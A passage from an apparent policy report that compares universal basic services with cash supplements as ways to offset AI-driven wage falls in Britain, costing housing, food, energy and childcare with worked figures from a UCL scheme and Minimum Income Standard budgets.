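The £20 supplement barely narrows the gaps in the previous table. The single adult who lives on benefits and has free buses and information is £216 a week short, and under the UCL rules the supplement would not change that. If she could keep her benefits in full as well as the £20, she would be £196 short. The same £44.5 billion, paid only to the poorest tenth of households, would give each household about £310 a week.

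Most of the problem comes from how the UCL group funded this payment, so the comparison doesn't prove that universal payments are useless. If the money came from owners of capital and people on benefits kept the full £20, nearly everyone on a low income would gain £20 a week, though that would still be far too little to live on.

### Combining services with an income

Büchs (2021), in *Sustainable welfare*, argues more generally for combining public services with a basic income. A basic income lets people buy what is on sale but does not ensure that the right things are on sale at a fair price. Public services deal with supply but leave people less choice. She would therefore use collective provision for things that are much the same for everyone, such as water, home energy, public transport and the internet, and cash for things like food and clothing. The amount of each would depend on the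 other. For example, a basic income could be smaller if everyone had some free electricity.

The MIS budget gives a rough idea of how much smaller. If all the water and energy in it were free to everyone, along with buses and information, a single adult would save £67 a week and the couple with children £103. The single adult would still need £416 a week. For people without a free home, Büchs's list therefore covers more than the UCL services do, but they would still need cash for most of the budget.

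She also suggests a form halfway between services and cash, in which the state could give everyone an equal free allocation of something like electricity and let people sell what they don't use. Equal shares would give large households more than they need, because people who live together each use less, and would give some old or disabled people too little. Trading would move electricity to people who need more, but they would have to pay for it, so a disabled person would need either a larger allocation or more cash.

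Büchs favours a partial basic income, which covers only part of people's needs, so that basic income and services don't compete for money. She leaves its size open and doesn't examine how to pay for it, which the UCL supplement shows are the hard parts. She also cites OECD modelling in which, under some designs, people on low to middle incomes lose most from a basic income because it replaces benefits they already receive.

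Other supporters of UBS would rather guarantee a minimum income, which tops people up to a set level and pays nothing to those already well above it. The Hot or Cool Institute considers this a more plausible complement to services than a basic income, arguing that an unconditional grant to everyone would be insufficient, unaffordable or both. McGann and Murphy, who study social policy in Ireland, also treat UBS as essential and ask what form of income support should go with it.

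A guarantee would fill the gaps at much lower cost, but the payments have to shrink as people earn more. Suppose the government guaranteed a single adult the £454 a week she needs on top of free buses and information. If it cut her payment by £1 for each £1 of take-home pay, the worker whose pay had fallen to £295 would have no more money than someone without a job. If it cut the payment by 50p instead, she would gain from working, but payments would continue until take-home pay reached £908 a week, so most workers would receive something.

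British benefits already have this problem. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation finds that a lone parent with two children who works part time on the National Living Wage has 59% of what she needs. Doubling her hours raises this only to 67%, because her Universal Credit falls and her childcare costs rise. Some people also don't claim means-tested benefits because of stigma or paperwork, which is one of Büchs's reasons for preferring a payment to everyone.

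Free services can make taking a job more worthwhile, which comparisons of UBS and UBI tend to miss. A single adult with a free home needs a guarantee of £256 a week instead of £454. If the guarantee shrank by 50p for each £1 earned, payments would stop at earnings of £512 a week, so far fewer workers would face the reduction. The state would have to pay for the home, but if people could keep it when their earnings rose, there would be less cash benefit to withdraw. This may be the best argument for combining UBS and UBI.

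### How large a supplement each test case needs

The last table shows how much extra cash a single adult with free buses and information, but no free home, would need each week. The middle columns show the amount that would restore her to where she was before the fall in pay, and the last two show the amount that would bring her up to MIS. The figures for job loss take current benefits into account. None of the figures in the table include the tax that would pay for the extra cash.

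| Test case | Restore worker on £422 | Restore clerk on £600 | Bring worker up to MIS | Bring clerk up to MIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay falls by 10% for everyone | £13 | £31 | £74 | None |
| Pay falls by 30% for the lower-paid half | £97 | None | £159 | None |
| One worker in ten loses all earnings | £155 | £333 | £216 | £216 |

With a free home, neither would need a supplement to reach the standard in the first two cases. In the third, each would need £162.

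The UCL figure of £20 a week is therefore about right for the mildest case, provided that the worker keeps most of it. Each £1 a week for 65 million people costs about £3.4 billion a year, so a universal payment of £13 would cost £44 billion. But everyone's pay has fallen in this case, so a tax on pay would fund the payment from the same people it is meant to help. Workers would gain on average only if the money came from another source.

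In the other two cases, a universal supplement would be implausibly expensive. Paying everyone £97 a week would cost £328 billion a year, and paying everyone £216 a week would cost £730 billion. Paying only the people affected is much cheaper. If there are 30 million workers, £97 a week for the lower-paid half would cost about £76 billion a year, and £216 a week for the 3 million who had lost their jobs would cost about £34 billion. That £34 billion is less than the cost of the UCL services, and it would bring all 3 million up to the standard if they lived alone. Families would need more, and some people with a working partner would need nothing.

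The clerk's £333 is harder to cover. A payment that brought her up to MIS would still leave her £117 a week worse off than before, which could easily be what she paid on her mortgage. A flat payment large enough for her would be far more than most other people need. A benefit worth a fixed share of her previous pay for a year or so would suit her better, giving her time to find work or sell the house. But it would do little for someone who had never had a job, and if the clerk's kind of work never came back, she too would eventually have to live on whatever the state guaranteed to everyone.

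## Whether free services keep their value as wages fall

A free service replaces lost pay pound for pound only if the household would otherwise have paid for it. For example, a family that already pays for broadband saves the whole bill when broadband becomes free. Free swimming lessons also benefit a family that would never have bought them, but that benefit is harder to measure. The AI that lowers wages may also change what services cost to provide, and so how many a government can afford.

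### How statisticians value a service

Ideally, economists would value a service at what each user would be willing to pay for it. Grilli, Schreyer and Zwijnenburg (2026), in *Distributional National Accounts*, call this the "virtual price". It varies between households, and nobody can readily observe it, because people don't choose how much schooling or surgery to take from the state in the way they choose groceries. Statisticians therefore use the cost of provision:

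measured consumption = what the household buys + (cost per unit of each service × amount the household receives)

If an operation costs the NHS £6,000, the patient counts as £6,000 better off, whether she would have paid £20,000 for it or £2,000.

British officials also value public services at what they cost to provide. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2025) treats spending on services as a "one-for-one cash gain" and divides it among households according to how likely each is to use them. The ONS values education at its cost per pupil and the NHS at the average cost of treating people of the same age and sex, adjusted for deprivation. A healthy woman of 30 therefore counts as receiving some NHS care even if she hasn't seen a doctor for years, which is reasonable if the NHS is a kind of insurance.

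Valuing services at cost can also understate what they are worth. The ONS method counts a subsidy to council tenants only where councils' housing accounts run a deficit. If rents cover a council's costs, its tenants count as receiving no subsidy, even if a private landlord would charge them twice as much.

### What existing services add to incomes

The table shows ONS figures for the year to March 2024, adjusted for household size.

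| Average household income | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before taxes and benefits | £9,600 | £116,600 | 12.2 |
| After cash benefits and direct taxes | £15,200 | £85,600 | 5.6 |
| After indirect taxes and services as well | £25,700 | £85,100 | 3.3 |

In the year to March 2024, taxes and benefits together raised the income of the poorest fifth by £16,100. Cash benefits, less direct taxes such as income tax, accounted for £5,600 of this. The other £10,500 was the value of services minus indirect taxes such as VAT. City AM's *Income for richest UK households is nearly four times larger than poorest* reports that two years earlier, indirect taxes took 28.3% of this group's disposable income. At the same rate, they would have taken about £4,300 in the year to March 2024, so the services would have been worth roughly £14,800, almost as much as the group's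 cash income. This estimate is consistent with the £13,000 that City AM gives for the earlier year.

This £14,800 does not compensate for a future fall in wages, because people already have these services. If the insurance clerk loses her £600 a week, she can still use the NHS, as she could before. Existing services limit how far her overall standard of living falls, but they don't replace any of the lost £600. Only additional services, or greater use of existing ones, could do that. The additional services that UCL proposed would cost £42 billion, which is small compared with existing spending. Ogden and Phillips (2023), in *The distribution of public service spending*, put British spending on public services and infrastructure at £509 billion in 2019–20, or £7,600 per person.

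Individual households can also receive much more or less than the average. NHS spending is high for young children and rises again from late middle age, and only households with pupils or students receive any state education. In the year to March 2017, state education was worth an average of £3,462 to non-retired households, according to the ONS, while bus and rail subsidies were worth £173 to the average household. A single office worker in her thirties would receive far less than £14,800.

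Other rich countries also rely heavily on public services. An OECD working paper, *The Impact of Publicly Provided Services on the Distribution of Resources*, covers education, health care, social housing, childcare and care of the elderly, which on average cost about 13% of GDP, slightly more than cash benefits. Counting these services as income raises the annual income of an average household in a typical OECD country from about $22,000 to $28,000 and reduces inequality by a fifth to a third, depending on the measure. The data end in 2007, and if the paper values services at what they cost to provide, its estimates have the same weakness as the British figures.

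Public services can keep living standards rising while people buy less. Grilli and colleagues found that in the Netherlands, the amount households bought fell by about 0.1% a year between 2015 and 2020, but consumption including public services rose by 0.54% a year, or 0.39% with a different method of adjusting for prices. The period includes the first year of the pandemic, when shops closed, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if wages fell. In New Zealand, purchases grew faster than consumption including public services.

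### What services are worth to the people who get them

Suppose a worker takes four bus trips a week at £2 each and would take ten if they were free. A free pass saves her the £8 she spends now. She must value the six extra trips at less than £2 each, or she would already be paying for them. If she values them at £1 each on average, they add £6, so the pass is worth £14 to her, although the ten trips would cost £20 at the normal fare.

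If she then loses her job and stops commuting, she might pay for only one trip a week but take six if they were free. The pass would be worth £2 for the trip she would have paid for and £1 for each of the other five, or £7 in total. It would lose half its value to her when she needs more help, whereas £14 a week in cash would still be worth £14. Some other services, such as legal advice about the dismissal, become more useful after a redundancy.

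*The Value of Medicaid* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, 2019) estimates how much Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, is worth to its users. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants than Medicaid places and chose among them by lottery, which allowed a fair comparison between winners and losers.

Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that recipients valued Medicaid at between $0.50 and $1.20 for each dollar of extra resources it used. The range is wide mainly because protection against large medical bills is hard to value. They also found that only 40% of Medicaid spending paid for extra resources. The other 60% covered losses that hospitals and others were already taking on patients who couldn't pay. Recipients therefore valued each dollar the government spent at about 20 to 48 cents.

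These figures don't transfer directly to Britain, where the NHS already treats people who can't pay. But part of the benefit of new services could still go to people other than the recipients. If a family gets free meals and stops using a food bank, some of the benefit goes to the food bank's donors. If a young man moves out of his parents' house into a free home, his parents get a room back. The money isn't wasted, but counting the full cost of a service as a gain to the recipient would exaggerate how much lost pay the service makes up for.

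In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (2019), Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran studied how a Mexican food programme affected local prices. The programme randomly assigned roughly 200 poor villages to receive boxes of food, cash of similar value, or nothing. The boxes came from outside the villages, so they added to the local food supply. Compared with the villages that got nothing, prices fell by 4% in the villages that received food and rose by a negligible amount in those that received cash. The effects were much larger in less developed villages, where shops had less competition and weaker links to the wider economy.

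The fall in prices helped anyone in the village who bought food, including people who received no box, but it hurt local shopkeepers and farmers. This is good evidence that supplying something in kind can also help people who don't receive it, where supply is otherwise hard to expand. It doesn't show how much families valued the boxes. British supermarkets compete fiercely and can bring in as much food as people will buy, so free meals would probably have little effect on what they charge.

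### When a service is worth more than it costs

The UCL claim that services always deliver greater value than cash is too strong, but it can be true of particular services. The comparison depends on what the state pays, what a household would pay in a shop, and how much of the shop price the service is worth to the person who gets it. A service is better than cash for that person if

value to her ÷ shop price > cost to the state ÷ shop price.

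If broadband costs £5 a week in the shops and the state can supply it for £3.50, free broadband is better than £3.50 in cash for anyone who values it at more than £3.50. The discount means a free service can beat cash even for people who value it at slightly less than the shop price. Without a discount, it can at best match cash. With the 15% overhead on the UCL meals, even someone who would have bought the meal anyway gets only 87p of value for each pound spent.

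Bulk buying is one source of such a discount, though households already get part of it from large retailers. Networks are another, because once a bus is running, an extra passenger costs very little until the seats are full. Free travel on half-empty buses can therefore be worth more than it costs. Each of the worker's six extra trips would then cost the state less than the £1 she values it at. On a crowded route that needs another bus and driver, the trips could easily cost more than they are worth to her.

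Sharing risks, which Coote emphasised, makes a service more valuable without making it cheaper. Suppose one person in ten will need £50,000 of care in old age, and nobody knows who. Someone who wants to be safe on her own has to save £50,000, but if everyone shares the risk, each pays only £5,000. Most people would probably pay more than that to remove the worry. A private insurer could in theory offer the same protection, but people who expect to need care are more likely to buy it, which raises the premium and drives away everyone else. Compulsory funding through tax avoids this. The protection becomes more valuable when wages fall, because people with smaller savings are less able to absorb a large bill.

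The insurance argument is strong for health and social care, where costs are large and unpredictable. It doesn't apply to broadband or a weekly bus fare, which people can easily budget for. Estimates of Medicaid's value to recipients are consistent with this, because the insurance was worth more to them than the extra resources only under some assumptions about risk.

### What falling wages do to the cost of services

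If AI lowers the pay of the people who provide a service, the service becomes cheaper. With everything else unchanged,

fall in cost = share of the cost that goes on staff × fall in wages.

The table applies this to a service that costs £100 before wages fall by 30%.

| Share of cost that goes on staff | New cost | Fall in cost | Cost relative to wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | £70 | 30% | No change |
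| 70% | £79 | 21% | 13% higher |
| 20% | £94 | 6% | 34% higher |

A service that is mostly people's time, such as home care, would be near the middle row or above it. One that relies on buildings, cables or fuel would be closer to the last row. In the last column, every service that needs anything besides labour becomes more expensive relative to pay. If people contributed the same share of their lower wages, they could fund less of such a service than before, even though its price had fallen.

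The saving also depends on whose wages fall. If AI replaces insurance clerks but bus drivers' pay stays the same, free buses cost the government as much to run as before. It could cut drivers' pay anyway, but that would reduce the incomes of some of the people the free buses are meant to help.

AI can also reduce the hours of work that a service needs. If a service cost £100, including £70 in wages, and software took over 40% of the staff hours, the wage bill would fall to £42. With £30 of other costs and perhaps £5 for the AI, the service would cost £77, slightly less than after a 30% pay cut. With both the pay cut and the reduced hours, it would cost about £64. This might also put some staff out of work, who would then need support themselves.

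Costs other than staff may rise. If physical capital becomes the main limit on production, as Growiec and colleagues expect, public services will have to compete for equipment with the rest of a fast-growing economy. In the bottom row of the table, a 10% rise in non-staff costs would bring the cost of the service to £102, making it more expensive despite the 30% fall in wages. Growiec and colleagues also think AI companies are currently charging low prices to expand quickly. A school or council that reorganised its services around cheap AI could face a larger bill later, when it might no longer have the staff to return to its old way of working.

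### Care and teaching may become relatively expensive

AI may do little to raise productivity in some services. Suppose a home carer and an insurance clerk each earn £100 a day, the carer for making six visits and the clerk for settling 30 claims. If AI lets the clerk settle 60 claims and her pay rises to £130, the care agency has to raise pay to about £130 or lose staff. A carer still makes only six visits, so the staff cost of each visit rises from £16.67 to about £21.67, with no change in the care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied it in the performing arts.

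In this example care becomes more expensive because other people earn more, and a society with higher wages can afford to pay more for care. If AI lowered everyone's pay instead, carers' wages would fall too and care would become cheaper. So rising care costs and a general fall in wages are unlikely to happen at the same time.

If AI took over clerks' work but not the work of carers and teachers, carers and teachers might become scarce and better paid. Free care would then cost the state more, while former clerks would have less income to tax. Clerks who moved into care would hold down carers' wages, but only as fast as they could train.

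People may also want a human to do work that a machine could do. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes a coffee chain that tried to run its shops with fewer staff and more automation, then decided this had been a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups and better seating led more customers to stay, and the company is now hiring more baristas per shop. This is one executive's explanation of one company's results, and people buy coffee partly because they enjoy the visit. The preference for human company is probably stronger in a nursery or care home than in a café, but weaker when someone is renewing a bus pass.

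Some of the work in services provided by people can still be automated. AI could mark homework or write up a carer's notes, which would leave more time for the children or the patient. That would slow the rise in costs but not stop it, because teaching and care would still need a person present.

Official figures based on cost would be misleading in both directions. If carers' pay rose by 30%, the people they visited would seem to be getting more from the state, even if the visits stayed the same. If AI cut the cost of a medical consultation from £40 to £25 without making it worse, patients would seem to be losing £15. Grilli and colleagues note that the price indexes many countries use to correct for such changes often track only inputs, and so miss gains in productivity. A government that wanted to know whether free services were making up for lower pay would do better to measure the bills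 households no longer had to pay, along with indicators such as waiting times and quality of care.

### Four questions to ask about each service

The value of a service to people whose pay has fallen depends on four questions:

1. How much cash spending does it remove from the household's budget?
2. What does AI do to the cost of providing it?
3. Is it still useful to someone without a job?
4. Can supply grow before people need it?

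Free childcare can save working parents a large expense. The Minimum Income Standard budget for a working couple with two young children includes £265 a week for childcare, and parents who need it to work have little choice about paying. The gain is smaller for families who now rely on grandparents, though the grandparents would get some of their time back.

AI probably won't make childcare much cheaper directly, since small children need adults to look after them. The cost depends mostly on nursery workers' pay. If pay makes up 70% of the cost, a 30% fall in pay would reduce the £265 to £209, while a 30% rise would increase it to £321. A government can't know which to budget for, and the difference is £112 a week for each family.

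The MIS budgets showed that childcare is much less useful to a parent who has lost her job. It would be valuable again as soon as she found work. Free childcare could make up the whole loss for a couple whose pay has fallen by 10%, but it wouldn't cover any of their food or rent if neither parent had work.

The supply of nursery places is harder to judge. New nurseries need premises and trained staff, so a government that waited for wages to fall before recruiting would be late, though layoffs elsewhere would make recruitment easier. Until there were enough places, parents without one would get nothing from the free service and would have to keep paying for care or stay at home.

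## Housing, food and energy

A free home would save most households more than any other service on the UCL list. Unlike free childcare, it would still be useful to someone who has lost her job. But homes take years to build, and their cost depends on land, materials and interest rates as well as wages. Food and energy also rely on physical resources that AI may not make cheaper.

### What 1.5 million homes would cost now

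In the costing by Portes and colleagues, the loan for the new homes came to £12.31 billion a year. The formula for a loan repaid in equal yearly amounts is

yearly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the sum borrowed (£283.5 billion in the UCL scheme, or £189,000 a home), r is the interest rate (1.8%) and n is the number of years (30).

Interest rates and building costs have both risen a great deal since 2017. The government's 30-year borrowing rate reached 6.029% on 1 October 2026, its highest since January 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK borrowing costs hit three-decade high* (2026). It had eased to 5.648% by 2 November, according to *英国30年期国债收益率跌超7个基点至5.648%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. *2025 Global Accounts of private registered providers*, which covers England's housing associations and similar landlords, reports £14.2 billion of development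 spending and 54,000 new social homes. That is about £263,000 per home, which is probably somewhat too high because the spending also covered other kinds of home.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment at £189,000 a home | Yearly payment at £263,000 a home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% (2017) | £12.3bn | £17.1bn |
| 5.648% (2 November 2026) | £19.8bn | £27.6bn |
| 6.029% (1 October 2026) | £20.7bn | £28.7bn |

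At the November rate and the current building cost, the payment is £27.6 billion, more than twice the UCL figure. Prices in general have risen by over a third since 2017, so the payment is worth about £20 billion in 2017 money. The real cost has still risen by roughly two thirds, mostly because of interest rates.

Xinhua's *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026) attributes the rise in rates to energy prices, inflation and worries about public debt, not to AI. But AI could keep rates high. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation makes investment more profitable, so a government borrowing for housing would have to compete for funds with firms building data centres and robots.

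The UCL estimate also leaves out repairs, which landlords normally pay for out of the rent. English housing associations expect to spend £10.9 billion a year on repairs and maintenance, or about £3,600 for each of their roughly 3 million homes. New homes should need less work. At half that amount per home, repairs to 1.5 million of them would add £2.7 billion a year.

The costing also omits many existing tenants. The scheme offered council tax relief and a utilities allowance to everyone in social housing, but the costing includes only 1.2 million existing council homes and leaves out housing association homes, which are more numerous. Each extra million homes would add about £1.8 billion a year.

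The government would offset some of these costs by spending less on housing benefit. Portes and colleagues put the saving at £4.2 billion, based on about 70% of tenants in the poorest fifth of households receiving an average of £76.50 a week. The saving would now be £6.6 billion if Universal Credit covers £120 a week of a low private rent, as it roughly does for a single adult. With repairs included and other costs left at their 2017 levels, the whole housing service would cost nearly £29 billion a year, compared with £13 billion in the original scheme.

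For tenants who already get help with their rent, a free home would mostly replace one benefit with another, but it would also protect them if rents rose and their benefit didn't. The government has frozen the Local Housing Allowance, which limits how much rent Universal Credit will cover, since 2024. By October 2025, the freeze had cut the disposable income of those affected by an average of 6%, according to research that the Joseph Rowntree Foundation cites. A government that provided free homes could still save money by neglecting repairs.

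### What a free home is worth

The 2026 Minimum Income Standard was the first to assume that every type of household rents privately. Earlier panels had assumed that pensioners and families lived in social housing. The 2026 panels still thought social housing was good enough, but no longer believed that people could get it within a reasonable time.

Using private instead of social rent raised the rent in a family's budget by 50.1%. A couple with two children who pay a private landlord £184 a week would therefore pay about £123 in social housing. That would save them £61 a week, more than free buses and information together. Making the social home rent-free would save another £123, and free council tax and utilities would bring the total saving to £288.

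The UCL figure of £86.87 a week is much lower because it was based on social rents in 2017. A free home has since become more valuable to the people who get one, but it also costs the state more. The loan for each home would now cost £354 a week for 30 years, compared with £158 in the original scheme. The average private rent in England was £250 a week in 2024–25, so the government could at first help more people for the same money by paying their rent.

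Building looks better over a longer period because the loan payment stays fixed while rents usually rise. If rents rose by 3% a year, a £250 rent would overtake the £354 loan payment after 12 years. The state would also own the home once it had repaid the loan. The New Economics Foundation's *Investing in social housing* (2026) describes this as a choice between "bricks" and "benefits", meaning that the government can either invest in lasting homes or keep paying benefits to help with rent.

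The housing charity Shelter is more optimistic about the public finances. Its *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) cites modelling in which the government cancels councils' housing debts and supports 280,000 new council homes over a decade, and the programme pays for itself within 20 years. Shelter campaigns for social housing, so its figures warrant some caution, but the larger difficulty for UBS is that council tenants pay rent. At the average social rent of £129 a week, 1.5 million homes would bring in about £10 billion a year. Some of that would come from Universal Credit, but the rest would be new money for repairs or more homes.

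A government could therefore build social homes and charge a low rent instead of making them free. Universal Credit would cover the rent of tenants who lost their jobs. This would give more people most of the protection of the UCL scheme. But help with rent shrinks as earnings rise, which discourages some tenants from taking better-paid work.

### The queue for a home

The UCL programme would have to complete about 214,000 homes a year to build 1.5 million in seven years. Shelter estimates that current funding in England will deliver about 18,000 homes for social rent a year, when the country needs 90,000. At 18,000 a year, the programme would take 83 years. Even at the 1990s average of 42,000 a year, given in the Resolution Foundation's *Housing Outlook Q3 2026* (2026), it would take 36 years.

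In 2025, 1.34 million households in England were waiting for a social home. The UCL programme could in principle house them all, but housing need extends beyond the waiting list. The UCL group expected its homes to meet less than a third of housing need even among the poorest households.

Waiting times depend heavily on where people live. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation cites expected waits for a home with at least three bedrooms ranging from 0.7 years in Tonbridge and Malling to 75.5 years in Mansfield. A father in one of the Cardiff groups, whose son is disabled, said he had been told to expect at least eight years. Councils must give preference to people who are homeless, overcrowded or ill, among others, and 55% of new tenancies in 2024–25 went to households with priority. An insurance clerk who had just lost her job but still had somewhere to live would probably be far down the list.

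Vienna is good evidence for large-scale public housing, but not for rent-free homes or quick relief. The city owns about 220,000 flats, which house roughly a quarter of its residents, and limited-profit associations house about as many again. Many middle earners qualify, and the city doesn't evict tenants whose pay later rises, so they can take a better job without risking their home. Tenants do pay rent, though usually much less than in the private market. Applicants normally need to have lived in Vienna for two years, and the city has been building public housing for about a century.

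The way Britain funds social housing could worsen the housing shortage in an AI-driven slump. The New Economics Foundation points out that much new social housing now depends on profits from private development, either through agreements with developers or because councils and housing associations build some homes for sale to fund the rest. Fewer social homes therefore get built when fewer people can afford to buy. After the Second World War, the state took on the financial risk and could keep building when private demand was weak.

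Councils can also buy existing homes, which is much faster than building. The New Economics Foundation favours this mainly as a way to cut the cost of temporary accommodation, but it could also help people who lose well-paid jobs. If the clerk could no longer pay her mortgage, a council could buy her flat and let it back to her. She would keep her home but would no longer gain if its price rose. The council would have to avoid bailing out lenders by paying too much.

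Controlling rents would be quicker still. *Rebuilding living standards and economic security* (Belfield, Tims and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting rent increases to the growth of prices or earnings, whichever is lower. Taken literally, the rule would make rents fall if AI reduced average earnings. A slightly looser version would save private renters almost £1,200 a year by 2030–31, or about £23 a week. This could offset more than half of a 10% pay cut for the worker who takes home £422 a week, but only a small part of a lost salary. Some landlords might sell up, leaving fewer homes to rent. Belfield and colleagues would soften the effect on landlords by restoring full tax relief on their mortgage interest.

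### How AI could affect rents and building costs

Cheaper labour would reduce the cost of building, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a £263,000 home consists of £80,000 for land, £80,000 for building workers' pay and £103,000 for everything else. If pay falls by 30%, the home costs £24,000 (9%) less. A 30% rise in the price of land would cancel out this saving, as would a rise in the interest rate from 5.648% to 7%, which would add 15% to the loan payments.

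AI could save more if robots did much of the construction, but capable robots may arrive well after AI has taken over office work. Better software could also help by shortening the design and planning stages, but only if councils approved more homes as a result. Neither change would create more land near where people want to live.

Rents could fall even if building costs did not. Belfield and colleagues report that private rents have taken about a third of household income over the past 15 to 20 years, which suggests that landlords charge what tenants can afford. If everyone's pay fell by 30% and rents eventually fell by the same proportion, the family's £184 rent would drop to £129. This would give the family part of the benefit of a free home, though probably only after a painful delay. AI might also reduce the advantage of living near city offices, and so lower rents in the most expensive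 places.

That outcome is less likely if AI lowers some people's pay while making others rich. If the economy grew as fast as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, owners of capital would have much more money to spend on land, whether for larger houses or for data centres. Tenants on lower wages would have to compete with them, so rent could take a larger share of their income.

Whether rents fall depends largely on who loses pay. They are most likely to fall when nearly everyone becomes poorer, and least likely when the losses are concentrated among tenants. Public housing protects tenants in the second case, because the state has already bought the land and can keep rents low whatever happens to land prices. A cash benefit would have to rise with rents to give the same protection. If rents collapsed instead, taxpayers would still be repaying expensive loans for homes that people could have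 rented cheaply.

On balance, social housing is a good long-term investment for a country worried about AI and wages, especially if it expects land to become more expensive. The government should start early and charge low rent. Social housing is too slow as a response to wages that have already fallen, and most people who had lost pay would need cash help with their rent or mortgage for years.

### Food

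Portes and colleagues considered three ways to provide free food, which differ in cost by a factor of about 600.

| Option | Who could use it | Meals a year | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace food banks | People whom food banks help now | 15.7 million | £34 million |
| A third of all meals | 2.2 million households worried about affording food | 1.87 billion | £4.0bn |
| Community food programme | Everyone | About 10 billion | £21.2bn |

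The first option would cost almost nothing relative to the national budget, but it would help people only in an emergency. The second, which the UCL group chose, would require someone to decide who qualified. If AI pushed another million households into food insecurity, its cost would rise by about £1.8 billion a year.

The third option would respond better to a fall in wages, because anyone could start to use it the day after a pay cut. The UCL group imagined public canteens and food boxes designed by communities. It assumed that people in the poorest households would eat 14 free meals a week and that hardly any of the richest would take part. The cost would rise automatically in a slump, as more people used the service. But seven free meals a week, worth about £13, would make up for a pay cut of only about 3% for a worker who takes home £422 a week, and the group called the programme "aspirational".

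All three estimates may be too low, because they allow only 28p a meal for everything besides the food. That might pay for packing and delivering a box of groceries, but surely not for cooking and serving a hot meal. At a more realistic £3 a meal, the second option would cost £5.6 billion and the third nearly £30 billion.

Lower wages would make the kitchens cheaper to run but would have little effect on ingredient prices, which depend on land, energy and transport. Some people who had lost their jobs would like a canteen for the company as much as the food, but most would probably prefer the £3 in cash.

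School meals are the best exception, because schools already have kitchens and the children are there at lunchtime. Between 2009 and 2011 the British government paid for a trial in which all primary school pupils in Newham and Durham could have a free lunch. The official evaluation found that these pupils made about two months' more progress than similar children elsewhere. In Wolverhampton, where the trial only extended free meals to more children from low-income families, the evaluation found no clear improvement. The trial covered a few areas that were not chosen at random, so it is only moderately good evidence that universal meals can improve pupils' progress as well as save parents money.

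Free school lunches save parents a useful but small amount. If a lunch costs £3 and there are 190 school days, a family saves £570 a year for each child, or about £11 a week. England already gives free lunches to all pupils in their first three years of school, and in 2025 the government announced that from September 2026 it would also cover every pupil whose family receives Universal Credit. Children whose parents lose their jobs to AI should therefore often qualify, but those in a family on middling pay that takes a 10% cut may not. Making lunches free for another million pupils would cost about £570 million a year, which seems good value compared with the rest of the UCL food programme, but for adults cash is better than free food.

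### Energy

In their UCL costing, Portes and colleagues based the £1,250 utilities allowance on social tenants' average bills for electricity, gas and water in 2014, and gave nothing to private tenants or homeowners. In the 2026 Minimum Income Standard, these bills come to £1,955 a year for a single adult and nearly £3,500 for a couple with two children. Covering them in full for the 2.7 million homes in the costing would cost between £5.3 billion and £9.4 billion a year, compared with £3.4 billion for the allowance. Giving £1,250 to every household in the country would cost about £34 billion a year.

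A fixed allowance also exposes tenants to price changes. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the regulator's cap on energy prices fell by 7% in April 2026 and rose by 13% in July, mainly because of the war with Iran. Someone with £1,250 to spend could therefore buy less energy in summer than in spring, and might well run short the following winter.

Belfield and colleagues would instead guarantee an amount of cheap energy. They would take about 20% off the price of the first 26 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 111 of gas a household uses each week, roughly half of a typical home's use. Families would get a larger allowance for each child, and people on means-tested or disability benefits would get their allowance free. Everyone would pay full price for anything above the allowance, so they would still have a reason to save energy. The scheme would cost £6.9 billion a year, about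 half the cost of the original UCL housing service.

If electricity costs 25p per kilowatt-hour and gas 6p, a single worker would save about £2.60 a week. If she lost her job and claimed Universal Credit, the saving would rise to about £13, around half of the £25 that the MIS budget allows her for fuel. She might also use more energy, because she would be at home during the day.

An equal energy allowance also needs little targeting, because it is worth far more to poor households as a share of income. In 2023–24, the poorest fifth of households spent 18% of their disposable income on energy, compared with 4% for the richest fifth. Poor households in badly insulated homes would still face high bills.

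AI could raise the price of electricity, because data centres use so much of it. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would consume as much as the basic electricity allowance of about 6.5 million households. If the AI running there were very profitable, its owner could pay far more for power than a family could. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so prices could rise well before supply caught up.

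Data centres could also make electricity cheaper for households. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to cover. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of energy, and better software might help grids carry more power over existing lines. Whether households gain or lose probably depends on how fast countries can build and who pays for new connections.

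An allowance measured in kilowatt-hours protects the household in either case, but it moves the risk to the government. At the prices above, making the basic allowance free for all 27.5 million households would cost nearly £19 billion a year. If prices rose by 50%, it would cost £28 billion. A government could limit its exposure by offering a discount to everyone and free energy only to people on benefits, as Belfield and colleagues suggest.

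Insulation would reduce the risk for both. The MIS budgets assume that private tenants live in homes with solid walls, which cost more to heat than the insulated homes typical of social housing. Insulating those walls would lower bills for decades, however AI affected energy prices. A guaranteed amount of cheap energy is worth having in the meantime, because the government can introduce it much faster than it can build homes. It is among the better services for cushioning a fall in wages, but a single worker who lost £42 a week would still have to find nearly all of that money elsewhere.

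## Health care, legal help, transport and information access

Health care and legal advice depend mostly on trained people, while buses, phones and broadband run on networks. AI could therefore change the cost of these services much more than the cost of homes, food or energy. A government could also expand most of them faster than it could build homes. But they make up only a small part of household spending, except for health care in countries where patients pay for it.

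### Health care

The NHS is already free, so spending more on it would not lower living costs for the poorest, as Moore acknowledged in her foreword to the UCL report by Portes and colleagues. But free health care does mean that people who have just lost their jobs do not have to pay for treatment.

That bill can be large in the United States. In March 2025, 165.6 million Americans under 65 had health insurance through an employer, according to *What Are the Recent Trends in Employer-Based Health Coverage?* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *Private Insurance* page puts the average cost of a family policy in 2026 at $28,303, of which workers pay $7,471 and employers pay $20,832. A worker with family cover who loses her job therefore loses about $400 a week in employer insurance contributions on top of her salary.

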